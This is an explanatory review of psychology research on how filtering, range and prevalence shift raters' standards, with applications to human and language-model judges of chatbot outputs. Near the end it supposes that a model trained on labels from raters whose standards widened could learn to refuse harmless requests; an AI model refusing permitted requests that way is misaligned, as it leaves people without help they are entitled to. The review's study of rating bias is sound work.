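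These results don't necessarily show that anyone's judgment has changed. People may see the items exactly as before but use the scale differently. Someone who calls a mouse "large" and an elephant "small" knows which is bigger, but is comparing each animal with others of its kind. Similarly, a rater who gives an average answer a 2 in a stream of strong answers may mean only that it is one of the weaker ones there.

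One of the best tests of this objection also resembles school marking. In *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) asked undergraduates to rate the overall performance of hypothetical students, mostly from their scores on two exams. The nine-point scale ran from "very very bad" to "very very good". Every rater saw the same 40 students, mixed with 120 others who were mostly weak for some raters and mostly strong for the rest. As in the other experiments, the 40 shared students got higher ratings when the others were mostly weak.

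By using two exams, Mellers and Birnbaum could find which stage of judgment the class affected. Suppose one student scored 20 on both exams and another scored 10 and 30. In a weak class, many students score between 10 and 20 and few between 20 and 30, so going from 10 to 20 passes more classmates than going from 20 to 30. If raters judged each score against the class and then added up their impressions, they would rate the student with two 20s above the other student in a weak class and below in a strong one. If they added the scores first and used the class only to choose a rating from 1 to 9, the two students would tie in both classes.

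The data fitted the second account. Mellers and Birnbaum estimated how much each exam score contributed to the overall impression, and the estimates were nearly identical in the two classes. Only the step from impression to rating had changed, as range-frequency theory describes. Giving some raters a chart of the class's scores made hardly any difference. These results are good evidence for the sceptic's view, at least when people combine two things of the same kind.

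The results are different when people weigh one kind of thing against another. Mellers and Birnbaum describe an earlier experiment by Mellers in which people judged how unfairly universities paid faculty members, given each person's salary and merit. The spread of salaries affected how large each salary seemed, and the spread of merit affected how great each person's merit seemed, before people compared the two. Cooke and Mellers reported in 1998 that the spacing of values can also change how people rank options by attractiveness, which would not happen if the spacing changed only how people used the numbers on the rating scale.

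Rating a chatbot's answer often involves this second kind of judgment, since the rater has to weigh accuracy against tone, or helpfulness against risk. If a filter removed all the badly inaccurate answers, small inaccuracies might seem larger and weigh more heavily against a friendly tone. This extrapolates from pay and merit to text, but the scale-use objection would not account for such a change.

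Even where the objection holds, it reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. A developer who trains a reward model to predict scores, or who releases only answers rated 5 or above, uses the rater's scores, not her private impressions. If she now gives a 4 to answers that used to get a 5, a developer with that cutoff will reject them even if her opinion of them hasn't changed. Forced choices avoid this problem because they use no scale.

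### Judging documents

Rating chatbot answers differs from judging squares or sugar solutions in an hour-long experiment. The answers vary in many respects rather than one, and raters usually have written definitions for each point on the scale. Assessing documents for search engines is more like rating chatbot answers. Assessors read a query and a document and record how relevant the document is, and developers use these labels to train and test search systems.

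In the best-known experiment, published in 2013, Scholer and colleagues found that assessors who first saw documents of low relevance rated later ones more highly than assessors who first saw moderately or highly relevant ones. They called this effect "threshold priming". Range-frequency theory and adaptation-level theory both predict a shift in this direction. The same shift is likely in a rater who moves from a stream of mostly bad outputs to an ordinary stream.

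Roegiest and Cormack (2016) tested the effect of filtering more directly in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*. They had people judge the same documents among others that a system had selected because it considered them likely to be relevant, because it was uncertain about them, or at random. People called the shared documents relevant 42% of the time when the others were selected as likely to be relevant, and 54% of the time when the others were selected by uncertainty or at random. Smucker and Jethani (2010) had already found a similar pattern in search results, where people were more likely to call a document relevant if the rest of the list was poor.

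A difference of 12 percentage points on identical documents is large enough to matter to anyone who treats labels as ground truth. *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery* (Roegiest, 2017) reports no substantial difference in judging time between the three methods, so timing would not have revealed the problem. The 12 points are the difference between relevance sampling and the other two methods combined. They show that a stream of promising documents makes people stricter, but not that a stream of uncertain documents has a different effect from a random one. The judgments were also yes or no, so they may partly reflect how common relevant documents were, which can shift a rater's criterion even when the range doesn't change.

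Not all the evidence on documents shows contrast. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) studied how the document just before a target affects the target's label. They took 400 queries from the search engine Bing and hired 220 assessors through its crowdsourcing platform. One group labelled a target document for each query as "bad", "good" or "perfect". Two other groups labelled the same targets right after labelling another document for the same query. Assessors who had labelled the first document "good" or "perfect" tended to give the target the same label, but those who had labelled it "bad" were less likely to label the target "bad".

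Shokouhi and colleagues see no real conflict with Scholer's result. They argue that one document is unlikely to change an assessor's general expectations but may lead her to expect the next one to be similar, while a long run of documents can move her whole standard. Sensory research also suggests that several processes operate at once. Schifferstein and Frijters note that people's ratings tend to move away from the previous item but towards the previous rating, and that these effects can largely cancel out. In their sweetness data, the previous solution had only a small effect, but the overall mix of solutions had a considerable one. The effect measured in an experiment with two chatbot answers in a row could therefore be the opposite of the effect of a month of filtered work.

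The direction of the long-run effect seems likely to hold for chatbot answers, since it appears with squares, sweetness, pay, exam results and documents. Its size is much less certain. Practised raters remember other streams of outputs, and in the pay experiment such memories outweighed the list for some participants. Written definitions may also reduce the effect, but the sweetness study suggests they would have to cover the middle of the scale as well as its ends. The 3-point gap in the worked example is best read as what could happen to a rater with no other standard to rely on.

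### The same effect in AI judges

Language models that judge documents in batches can show threshold priming too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, gave models batches of documents to rate from 0 to 3, with each score defined in the prompt. The earlier documents in a batch all had a true score of either 0 or 3, and the later ones all had a true score of 2. The researchers ran 20 trials on each of ten topics.

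With four documents in each part, GPT-4o rated the later documents 1.67 on average after irrelevant ones and 1.08 after highly relevant ones. With eight in each part, the averages were 2.06 and 1.29, so the gap widened from about 0.6 to 0.8 points. The largest differences were on particular topics. For a question about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-3.5's average in the longer batches was 1.84 after irrelevant documents and 0.61 after relevant ones. For a question about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4o instead gave higher ratings after relevant documents in the shorter batches.

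LLaMA-2-70B behaved like the other models in the shortest batches, but it showed no significant effect when the second part was longer and gave slightly higher ratings to documents that followed relevant ones in the longest batches. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reversal may resemble Shokouhi's finding that people's labels are pulled towards the previous label, but did not test the idea.

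Instructing a model to adopt a personality can reduce threshold priming, but a personality that works on one model may not work on another. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, tested ten personalities on three models, in eight set-ups each. A highly agreeable personality reduced the effect in all eight set-ups for both LLaMA-3 models and in none for GPT-3.5. The experiment did not measure whether the personalities made the ratings more accurate. All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

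Unlike a human rater, an AI judge can rate each answer in a fresh conversation, without having seen the others. If developers send it answers in batches to save money, its scores may depend on what else is in the batch. In a pipeline that escalates answers with middling scores to people, the other answers in the batch would then also affect which ones people see.

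## How do people judge when faults become rarer or more common?

Some raters decide whether each output has a fault instead of scoring it. A filter may affect these raters mainly by changing prevalence, the share of outputs they see that are faulty. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, and they raise more false alarms when targets are very common. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for an object in a cluttered picture. Airport security and cancer screening motivated much of this research.

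### Weapons in luggage

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. The pictures were meant to be ambiguous like X-rays, as Wolfe explains in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016). The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The same laboratory then ran the test with simulated luggage, assembled from real X-ray images of weapons and other objects. Cain's *Vigilance decrement* illustrates the comparison with 20 bags that contain guns or knives. People miss about 20% of these bags when they are in a stack of 40, but over 40% when they are in a stack of 1,000.

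Very common targets have the opposite effect. In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert had 12 people search simulated luggage for weapons, and the share of bags containing one rose from 50% to 98%. Nafziger (2010), in *Could Radiologists "Rehearsing" Positive Findings Alter Mammogram Accuracy?*, reports that the searchers missed fewer weapons but that their false alarm rate rose from 15% to 58%. A filter that removes most of the fault-free outputs could therefore lead raters to find faults that aren't there.

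Some kinds of target are far rarer than 1%. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect luggage. Each time an item's frequency halved, the detection rate fell by roughly the same number of percentage points. Players were very poor at finding the rarest items. This matters for AI outputs because a particular fault can be extremely rare even in a stream with many faults. A rater might flag factual errors every few minutes but see instructions for making a weapon once a year.

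### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

Wolfe and Van Wert explained their results with two thresholds. The criterion is how much evidence a person needs before reporting a target, and the quitting threshold is how long they search before deciding there is nothing to find. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner. Wolfe told Nafziger that people will rummage for a long time in the kitchen drawer where they keep the can opener, but won't search it very hard for a gold nugget.

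Eye-tracking studies support the idea that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. According to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look directly at fewer objects in each image. A rater who looks for invented references in a long report must similarly decide when to stop checking.

A shorter search can lower a rater's sensitivity (d′), while a stricter criterion leaves it unchanged. Suppose the rater from the first section, who has a d′ of 2 with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, starts approving a quarter of the outputs without reading them. She then catches 63% of the faults and flags 12% of the sound outputs, so her d′ falls to about 1.5.

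The best summary of the evidence suggests that the criterion accounts for most of the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people performed when 1–30% of the images contained a target and when 40–60% did. Low prevalence made the criterion stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect by the standards of psychology. The average change in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the type of image nor the searchers' expertise made a reliable difference.

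Caruso and colleagues estimate that a new study could find a shift of anywhere from 0.1 to 3.5 standard deviations. The shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The true average may therefore be lower than 1.8, although bias seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

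Shifts were also larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. People learn from this feedback how rare the targets are. Many raters of AI outputs never find out whether a particular judgment was correct, so these experiments probably overstate how much their judgments would shift. In some tasks without feedback, the shift even reverses, as the next section describes.

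### The best criterion depends on the stream

A stricter criterion for rare faults isn't necessarily a mistake. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate the criterion that produces the fewest errors. Suppose that the evidence from sound and faulty outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, and that x is the strength of the evidence, measured from the point halfway between their averages. A faulty output is then exp(d′x) times as likely as a sound one to produce evidence of strength x. But if p is the prevalence, there are (1 − p)/p sound outputs for every faulty one. The rater should therefore say yes only when exp(d′x) is greater than (1 − p)/p. Taking logarithms gives the best criterion, c:

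c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

At 50% prevalence, c is 0, the halfway point, and a rater with a d′ of 2 catches her usual 84% of the faults and flags her usual 16% of the sound outputs. At 5% prevalence there are 19 sound outputs for every faulty one, so c is ln(19)/2, or about 1.47. She then catches only 32% of the faults, but flags fewer than 1% of the sound outputs.

A reviewer who used the halfway criterion on 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty, would miss about 8 faults and raise about 151 false alarms. With the stricter criterion, she would miss about 34 faults and raise about 6 false alarms. Her total errors would fall from about 159 to 40, even though she would miss about four times as many faults.

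The next table shows the formula's results for the four filters from the first section, with d′ fixed at 2. In practice, d′ would fall when a filter leaves mostly borderline answers.

| Filter | Share of faulty answers | Faults flagged | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 11% |
| Removes the clearly good | 57% | 87% | 20% |
| Removes the clearly bad | 14% | 54% | 3% |
| Removes both | 25% | 67% | 6% |
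| Keeps only close pairs | 40% | 79% | 11% |

A filter that removes the clearly bad answers narrows the range of quality a rater sees and makes faults rarer. Range-frequency theory predicts that the narrower range will lead her to rate the remaining weak answers lower, but the low-prevalence effect predicts that she will be less willing to call those answers faulty because faults are rarer.

People seem to shift their criterion less than is optimal under the formula. For a rater with a d′ of 2, the optimal criterion gives a false alarm rate of 83% at 98% prevalence, compared with the 58% that Wolfe and Van Wert observed. At 2% prevalence, it gives a miss rate of 83%, about twice that of the luggage volunteers. The volunteers' d′ may have differed from 2, but they may also have cared more about missing a weapon than about a false alarm, whereas the formula weights the two errors equally. If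 a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 5% prevalence would be back at the halfway point.

A criterion that is ideal for the rater's own stream can still cause problems when developers use her labels elsewhere. Suppose one team works on a stream with 50% faults and another on a stream with 5%, and both follow the formula. The first team flags 84% of the faults it sees and the second flags 32%, although the faults are of the same kind. A model trained on the pooled labels would learn from contradictory examples. If developers trained it only on the second team's labels, it would learn to let most faults pass, and they might then use it to screen outputs from a new system whose faults are common.

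Fault counts would also be misleading. The second team would flag about 2% of the outputs it reviews when 5% are faulty, so a tenfold difference in the true fault rate would look more than twentyfold.

Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the problem either. If two raters judge the 5% stream independently with the halfway criterion, they agree on 73% of outputs. If both adopt the stricter criterion, they agree on 97%, mostly because both rate almost everything as fine. A developer could easily mistake the higher agreement for better judgment.

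A second rater also catches fewer of the missed faults than one might expect. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010) reports an experiment where two people inspected the same sequence of simulated bags. In the standard version of the test, individuals missed 40% of the weapons when prevalence was 1%. If two people's misses were independent, a pair would miss only 16%. But pairs did only slightly better than individuals, because the extra misses at low prevalence tended to fall on the same bags.

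### Did people just press the wrong key?

Some psychologists proposed a much less worrying explanation for the missed targets. Someone who has pressed "absent" a hundred times in a row may press it again out of habit and notice the target a moment too late. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff tested this by letting people take back their last answer.

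Twenty young adults searched for tools among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. A tool appeared in 50% of the pictures in one block, 10% in another and 2% in a third. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous response.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
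| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Participants used the key almost entirely to correct misses. They got no feedback, so they must have realized that they had missed something. Those who couldn't make corrections also slowed down after a miss. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on misses when people can correct their answers.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion. After corrections, the share of tools people missed was still more than twice as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, and each saw just 20 tools in the 2% block.

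The miss and false alarm rates of the group without corrections imply a d′ of about 3.7 in all three blocks, so only the criterion appears to have changed, although this estimate depends on a few false alarms. The criterion is calculated from key presses, so it doesn't show whether people wanted more evidence or pressed "absent" out of habit.

Other experiments suggest that slips are only part of the explanation. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* describes a version of the luggage test in which a warning appeared whenever people answered "absent" too quickly. The warnings slowed these answers by about 700 milliseconds, but people still missed 40% of the weapons. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people might have waited before starting to search, or that the delay might have been too short to overcome the habit.

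The results of the high-prevalence experiment are harder to explain by hasty key presses. Nearly every bag contained a weapon, but people did not answer "present" any faster, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. They still raised many more false alarms. According to Nafziger, they also took longer over the bags without a weapon.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe responded to Fleck and Mitroff in 2009, reporting that people often miss some types of rare target even when they can correct themselves. People who compare photographs of faces also still miss rare mismatches, even when they can change their answers or look again.

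For AI outputs, the dispute matters mainly when raters work very fast. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per picture on average. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that such slips explain missed cancers. A rater who takes a minute to read an answer is also unlikely to approve it by accident, but she may still have become stricter about what counts as a fault.

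### Radiologists

Researchers rarely know which cases experts miss in their ordinary work, so it is hard to test whether rarity affects them there. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, solved this by adding 100 mammograms with known outcomes, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work. They spread the additions over nine months, so the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists did the screening, and each added case was read by one of them. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where prevalence was 50%.

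The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers the clinic had missed, and at least one found each of the other eight. Wolfe suggests that low prevalence might cause about half of all misses in breast cancer screening. He also reports similar effects in specialists who read cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners.

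That estimate assumes that prevalence explains the whole difference between 30% and 12%, but the two settings differed in other ways. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful.

The false alarm rates suggest that something besides the criterion may have changed. Radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that was not statistically significant. If only their criterion had changed, false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10% as misses rose from 12% to 30%. The reported rates give a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. This difference in d′ could be due to chance, since there were only 50 cases of each kind and different radiologists in each setting, but the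 radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic.

An earlier laboratory study seems to contradict these results. In 2003, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy, measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible criterion. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the disease looks more suspicious to the radiologist than a randomly chosen case without it.

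Moving the criterion moves a rater to another point on the same curve, so it leaves the AUC unchanged. In the earlier example, the rater who catches 84% of faults and the one who catches 32% both have an AUC of about 0.92. Gur's result therefore shows that prevalence did not noticeably affect how well the radiologists ranked the cases, but they could still have missed more disease when it was rarer. In 2008, Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, in a way that Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a shifted criterion.

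Such a shift does no harm if it leaves a rater's ranking intact and developers use her confidence scores only to rank outputs from the same stream. It can matter when developers use her yes-or-no labels to block outputs or count faults, because two raters with the same AUC can then give very different results.

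## When do standards widen as clear cases disappear?

The low-prevalence effect and range-frequency theory predict opposite shifts in judgment when faults become rare, and psychologists have observed both. In prevalence-induced concept change, which occurs under some conditions, people widen a category as clear examples disappear, including cases they used to leave out. The direction of the shift seems to depend largely on whether people learn if their answers were right, and many raters of AI outputs never do.

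### Blue dots

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, for half a second each. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and the students pressed one key for "blue" and another for "not blue". Nobody told them whether they were right. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. This share stayed at 50% for one group, but for the other it fell in steps to 40%, 28%, 16% and, from the 351st dot onwards, 6%.

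The first group judged the dots the same way at the end as at the start. The second group began to call dots "blue" that they had earlier called "not blue". Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*. To illustrate how large the change can be, they chose a dot a third of the way from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, the share of young adults who called this dot "blue" rose from 19% in the first 200 trials to 73% in the last 200. The change would be smaller for dots near either end of the range.

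Levari and colleagues ran seven studies, several of which tried to prevent the shift:

| Study | Participants | What they judged | What happened to the category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Dots | Blue fell gradually from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | Dots | Same, with a warning that blue would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | Dots | Same, with some people told or paid to be consistent | Widened in all versions |
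| 4 | 37 | Dots | Blue fell to 6% gradually or all at once | Widened equally |
| 5 | 22 | Dots | Blue rose from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Faces | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | Research proposals | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | Widened |

In the third study, some students were asked to do their best to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again. Others were also told that the five most consistent participants would each win $10. The coefficient for the shift, relative to the stable group, was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. The bonus seems to have reduced the shift, but most of it remained, and the instruction alone may have increased it. These coefficients are hard to translate into percentages of dots, and a $10 prize is a weak test of financial incentives. Still,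 it is difficult for people to follow an instruction to be consistent when they can't tell that their standard has moved.

In the fifth study, students stopped calling some borderline dots blue as blue dots became more common. Likewise, if a filter makes faults more common, for example by removing the clearly good outputs, raters might start to accept mild faults.

### Faces and written proposals

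The last two studies tested less clear-cut categories. In the sixth study, Levari and colleagues blended computer-generated faces into a series that earlier raters judged to run from unthreatening to very threatening. As threatening faces became rare, students judged more of the milder ones to be threats.

The seventh study is closer to the work of rating AI outputs, because participants read short texts and applied a loosely defined standard. Acting as members of an ethics board, they approved or rejected 240 research proposals, with no time limit. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would tell people that a plant was a natural remedy for itching when it actually caused itching, and then give it to them. Participants rejected more of the ambiguous proposals once the plainly unethical ones became rare.

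The shift seems to be smaller for text than for colours. In Devine and colleagues' study, young adults' rejections of a proposal a third of the way along the ethics scale rose from 33% to 50%, a much smaller change than for the dot.

Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) also found a small effect in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*. They asked 138 students whether statements such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw" described part of a mental illness. When statements about severe symptoms became rare, students became more likely to say that other statements did. The result was barely statistically significant, and Speerforck and colleagues estimate that a study of this size would detect such an effect about 65% of the time, so the study needs repeating.

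### Why feedback changes the direction

Levari later worked with Wolfe, whose laboratory had discovered the low-prevalence effect in visual search, to find out why their experiments disagreed. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) points to a difference in procedure. Searchers in Wolfe's laboratory usually learned after each picture whether they had been right, while Levari's students did not.

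Participants recruited online judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without, and the analysis included 51 people. In each condition, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the colour range, and then the share dropped to 10% without warning. The feedback set the boundary of "blue" at the exact middle of the range.

After the drop, people who got feedback called fewer dots blue, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, while people without feedback called more dots blue. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed in either condition, so the main change was in the criterion. In a pilot experiment, the shift was 1.2 standard deviations with feedback and 0.6 in the opposite direction without it.

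Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their behaviour steady, using whatever they can monitor. Without feedback, they can only notice how often they say "yes", but feedback also lets them notice what kind of errors they make.

The rater from the first section, who catches 84% of faults and wrongly flags 16% of sound outputs, shows how this could work. At 50% prevalence, she flags 50 of every 100 outputs. If prevalence drops to 10% and her criterion stays the same, she flags about 23. Without feedback, she may suspect that she has started to overlook faults and respond by flagging more doubtful cases.

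With feedback, the signal is instead the corrections she receives. At 50% prevalence, she makes eight misses and eight false alarms per 100 outputs. At 10%, she makes between one and two misses and about 14 false alarms. Almost every correction is now for flagging a sound output, so she learns to flag less. With or without feedback, she is reacting to a change in the stream, because her own judgment had not changed when the signals did.

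The order of the conditions also mattered. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who began without feedback widened the rounded category when rounded shapes became rare, but those who had just finished the part with feedback kept roughly the strict criterion they had learned there. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a later paper on judging skin lesions, also found lasting effects of this kind.

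### Cells, fingerprints and letters

Later experiments mostly confirm that feedback makes people stricter when targets are rare. The evidence for widening without feedback is more mixed.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, showed images of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. They asked participants to identify blast cells, which are abnormal cells that often indicate leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became less willing to call a cell a blast if they received feedback, although the professionals' criterion moved less.

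Without feedback, neither novices nor professionals reliably changed their criterion for saying "blast". On a scale where 0 is the halfway point and lower numbers mean more willingness to say "blast", the criterion among people who started without feedback moved from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals. Both changes are toward a wider standard, but these groups had only 13 and 9 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

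In *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification* (Growns and Kukucka, 2021), 287 people each judged 100 pairs of fingerprints. The prints matched in 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs. The proportion of matches affected people's errors only if they received feedback. With feedback, they missed more matches when matches were rare and wrongly called more pairs matches when matches were common, mostly because their criterion for calling a pair a match had shifted.

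By contrast, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found signs of widening in a visual search task. People looked for a T among Ls, and a T was present in either 80% or 20% of the displays. With feedback, 106 people missed more Ts when they were rare and stopped searching sooner on displays without one. Another 98 people got no feedback. Prevalence had no reliable effect on their misses or search times, but they made more false alarms when Ts were rare.

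Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe reviewed the earlier literature and concluded that widening is most reliable when people get no feedback, don't know how common the target is and have no clear standard for what counts. Judgments of blueness and ethics lack a clear standard, but face matching has one because two photographs either show the same person or don't. Without feedback, results varied across the three face-matching studies they cite. One found that people became more willing to report the rare category, one found a small shift in that direction and one found no change.

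Knowing the base rate can make people stricter even without feedback. In an earlier study by Trueblood, novices and experts who learned the share of blast cells before each block became stricter when that share was low. Radiologists' knowledge that cancer is rare in the clinic may likewise explain why they miss more cancers there, even though they seldom get immediate feedback.

These conditions don't fit every result. Cox found more false alarms even though a T is clearly different from an L. The students in Levari's study also widened their category of "blue" after a warning that blue dots would become rarer. That warning gave only the direction of the change, while Trueblood's participants learned the actual rate, and this may be the important difference.

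Rewards seem to matter less than feedback. In *The joint effect of feedback order and reward schemes*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) set rewards so that rare and common targets had the same expected value, and in a second experiment they added severe penalties for misses. Neither scheme had much effect. People who started without feedback were more willing to report targets than people who started with feedback and then lost it, which agrees with Lyu and colleagues' result.

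### Other explanations for widening

The idea that people monitor how often they say "yes" does not easily explain Levari's warning experiment, because someone who expects blue dots to become rarer has no reason to worry when she presses the "blue" key less often. Lyu and colleagues reply that people often fail to account properly for base rates, even when they know them.

Range-frequency theory explains the widening without any such worry. Suppose dots range from 0 (very purple) to 100 (very blue) and are evenly spread within each half. A person scores each dot by averaging its position in the range with the share of dots it is bluer than, and calls it blue if the score is above 0.5. With equal numbers of purple and blue dots, the boundary is at 50. When only 6% of the dots are blue, a dot at 35 is still 35% of the way up the range, but it is now bluer than about 66% of the dots she sees.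 Its score is therefore about 0.5, so the boundary has moved from 50 to about 35. Warnings and payments needn't change this, because she may believe she is applying the same standard throughout.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) summarizes Levari's 2022 test of this account. When Levari extended the range of the rare category so that borderline items kept the same relative position, the shift shrank or disappeared. This result strongly supports the account, because an explanation based only on how often people say "yes" doesn't predict it.

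The 2025 conference abstract *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes two replications of the colour shift. Range-frequency theory and a rival model, in which people continually adjust their criterion, could both predict the shift's size and timing. In another experiment, people rated the similarity of colours without categorising them, and the ratings changed when 90% of the colours came from one category. So people may come to see borderline cases differently, as well as label them differently.

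A further possibility is that people contrast each item with the last few they saw. Robert Wilson proposed a model of this process in 2018, which Devine and colleagues used in their study:

P(blue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β0 + βf f + βF F + βC C)))

Here f is the colour of the current dot, F is a running total of recent colours and C is a running total of recent answers, with the latest ones counting most. The β terms are weights. As in the sweetness research described earlier, recent items push the next judgment away from them, while recent answers pull it towards them. When blue dots are rare, the recent colours therefore widen the category "blue" and the recent answers narrow it. Both influences are also present when prevalence is stable, so the model doesn't need a special mechanism for rare categories.

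Devine and colleagues used the model to compare 60 adults aged 18 to 35 with 60 adults aged 60 or over. The older adults' idea of "blue" shifted less. The share of them who called the dot a third of the way along the range blue rose from 30% to 58%, about half the young adults' increase. Their ethical judgments did not shift reliably. In the model, a stronger tendency to repeat earlier answers accounts for part of the age difference on dots, but there were no notable age differences in the ethics task.

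The older adults also took about 0.2 seconds longer per dot and 2.4 seconds longer per proposal. In Levari's original experiments, the shift was also smallest for research proposals, which appeared about five seconds apart, while the other items appeared less than a second apart. If contrast with recent items fades within seconds, it may have little effect on a rater who spends several minutes on each answer. Devine and colleagues could not tell whether the longer gaps weakened the shift or slower participants were more careful.

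However, the last few items can't fully explain how standards shift. In the blood-cell experiment, novices who had just finished the part with feedback were still strict at the end of the next 120 images, even though half of those images showed blast cells. If only the last few items mattered, their standards would have recovered quickly.

Some categories also seem to widen more readily than others. Albrecht and Spektor cite research in which young women's judgments of body size shifted when thin bodies became rarer or more common, while young men's judgments shifted only when the prevalence of muscular bodies changed.

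Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a neural network would widen a category as people do. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that processes items in sequence, on a stream where one of two categories fell from 50% to 10% of items. In a test where that category was rare, the network recognized only 61% of its members, so it had the opposite bias to Levari's students. But the network was trained to match the correct labels, which resembles judging with feedback. It was also tiny, so the result is weak evidence about the large language models that developers use as judges. In the document-rating experiments described earlier, those models usually showed contrast effects like people's.

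### What to expect from raters of AI outputs

Many raters work under the conditions in which standards are most likely to widen. They rarely learn whether a label was right, they may not know what share of outputs is faulty, and terms such as "harmful" or "unhelpful" leave a lot to their judgment. If a filter removes the explicit threats a moderator used to see, she might start to flag rude jokes. A model trained on her labels could then learn to refuse harmless requests.

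Range-frequency theory can be used to estimate how the four filters from the first section would affect such a rater. Suppose she compares answers only with others in her current stream and calls an answer faulty if she would rate it 3 or lower on the 7-point scale. Without a filter, this rule gives the original standard, under which levels 1 to 4 are faulty.

| Filter | Faulty by the original standard | Levels she calls faulty | Share she calls faulty |
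|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1–4 | 40% |
| Removes the clearly good | 57% | 1–3 | 43% |
| Removes the clearly bad | 14% | 4–6 | 43% |
| Removes both | 25% | 4–5 | 50% |
| Keeps only close pairs | 40% | 1–4 | 40% |

When the filter removes the clearly bad answers, the true share of faults falls by almost two-thirds, but the share reported by a rater without regular feedback hardly changes. Levari and colleagues describe the same problem in institutions that reduce a social problem but don't recognize their success. A rater with regular feedback would instead flag too few of the remaining faults, making the improvement look larger than it was. Developers therefore need to know how much feedback their raters get before they can interpret a change in the number of reported faults.

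A wider standard is sometimes appropriate. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. For raters, a relative standard works well if they only need to find the weakest answers in a batch.

The shift may not be as large in AI rating as it was with dots. Raters usually have written guidelines, read far longer texts, and work for weeks instead of one session. The experiments also removed examples from only one end of the range. The students in Levari's study kept seeing very purple dots, whereas a filter based on a machine's confidence can remove both the best and the worst outputs. The effect on text was small in the mental illness study, and the professionals who judged blood cells showed no reliable shift without feedback.

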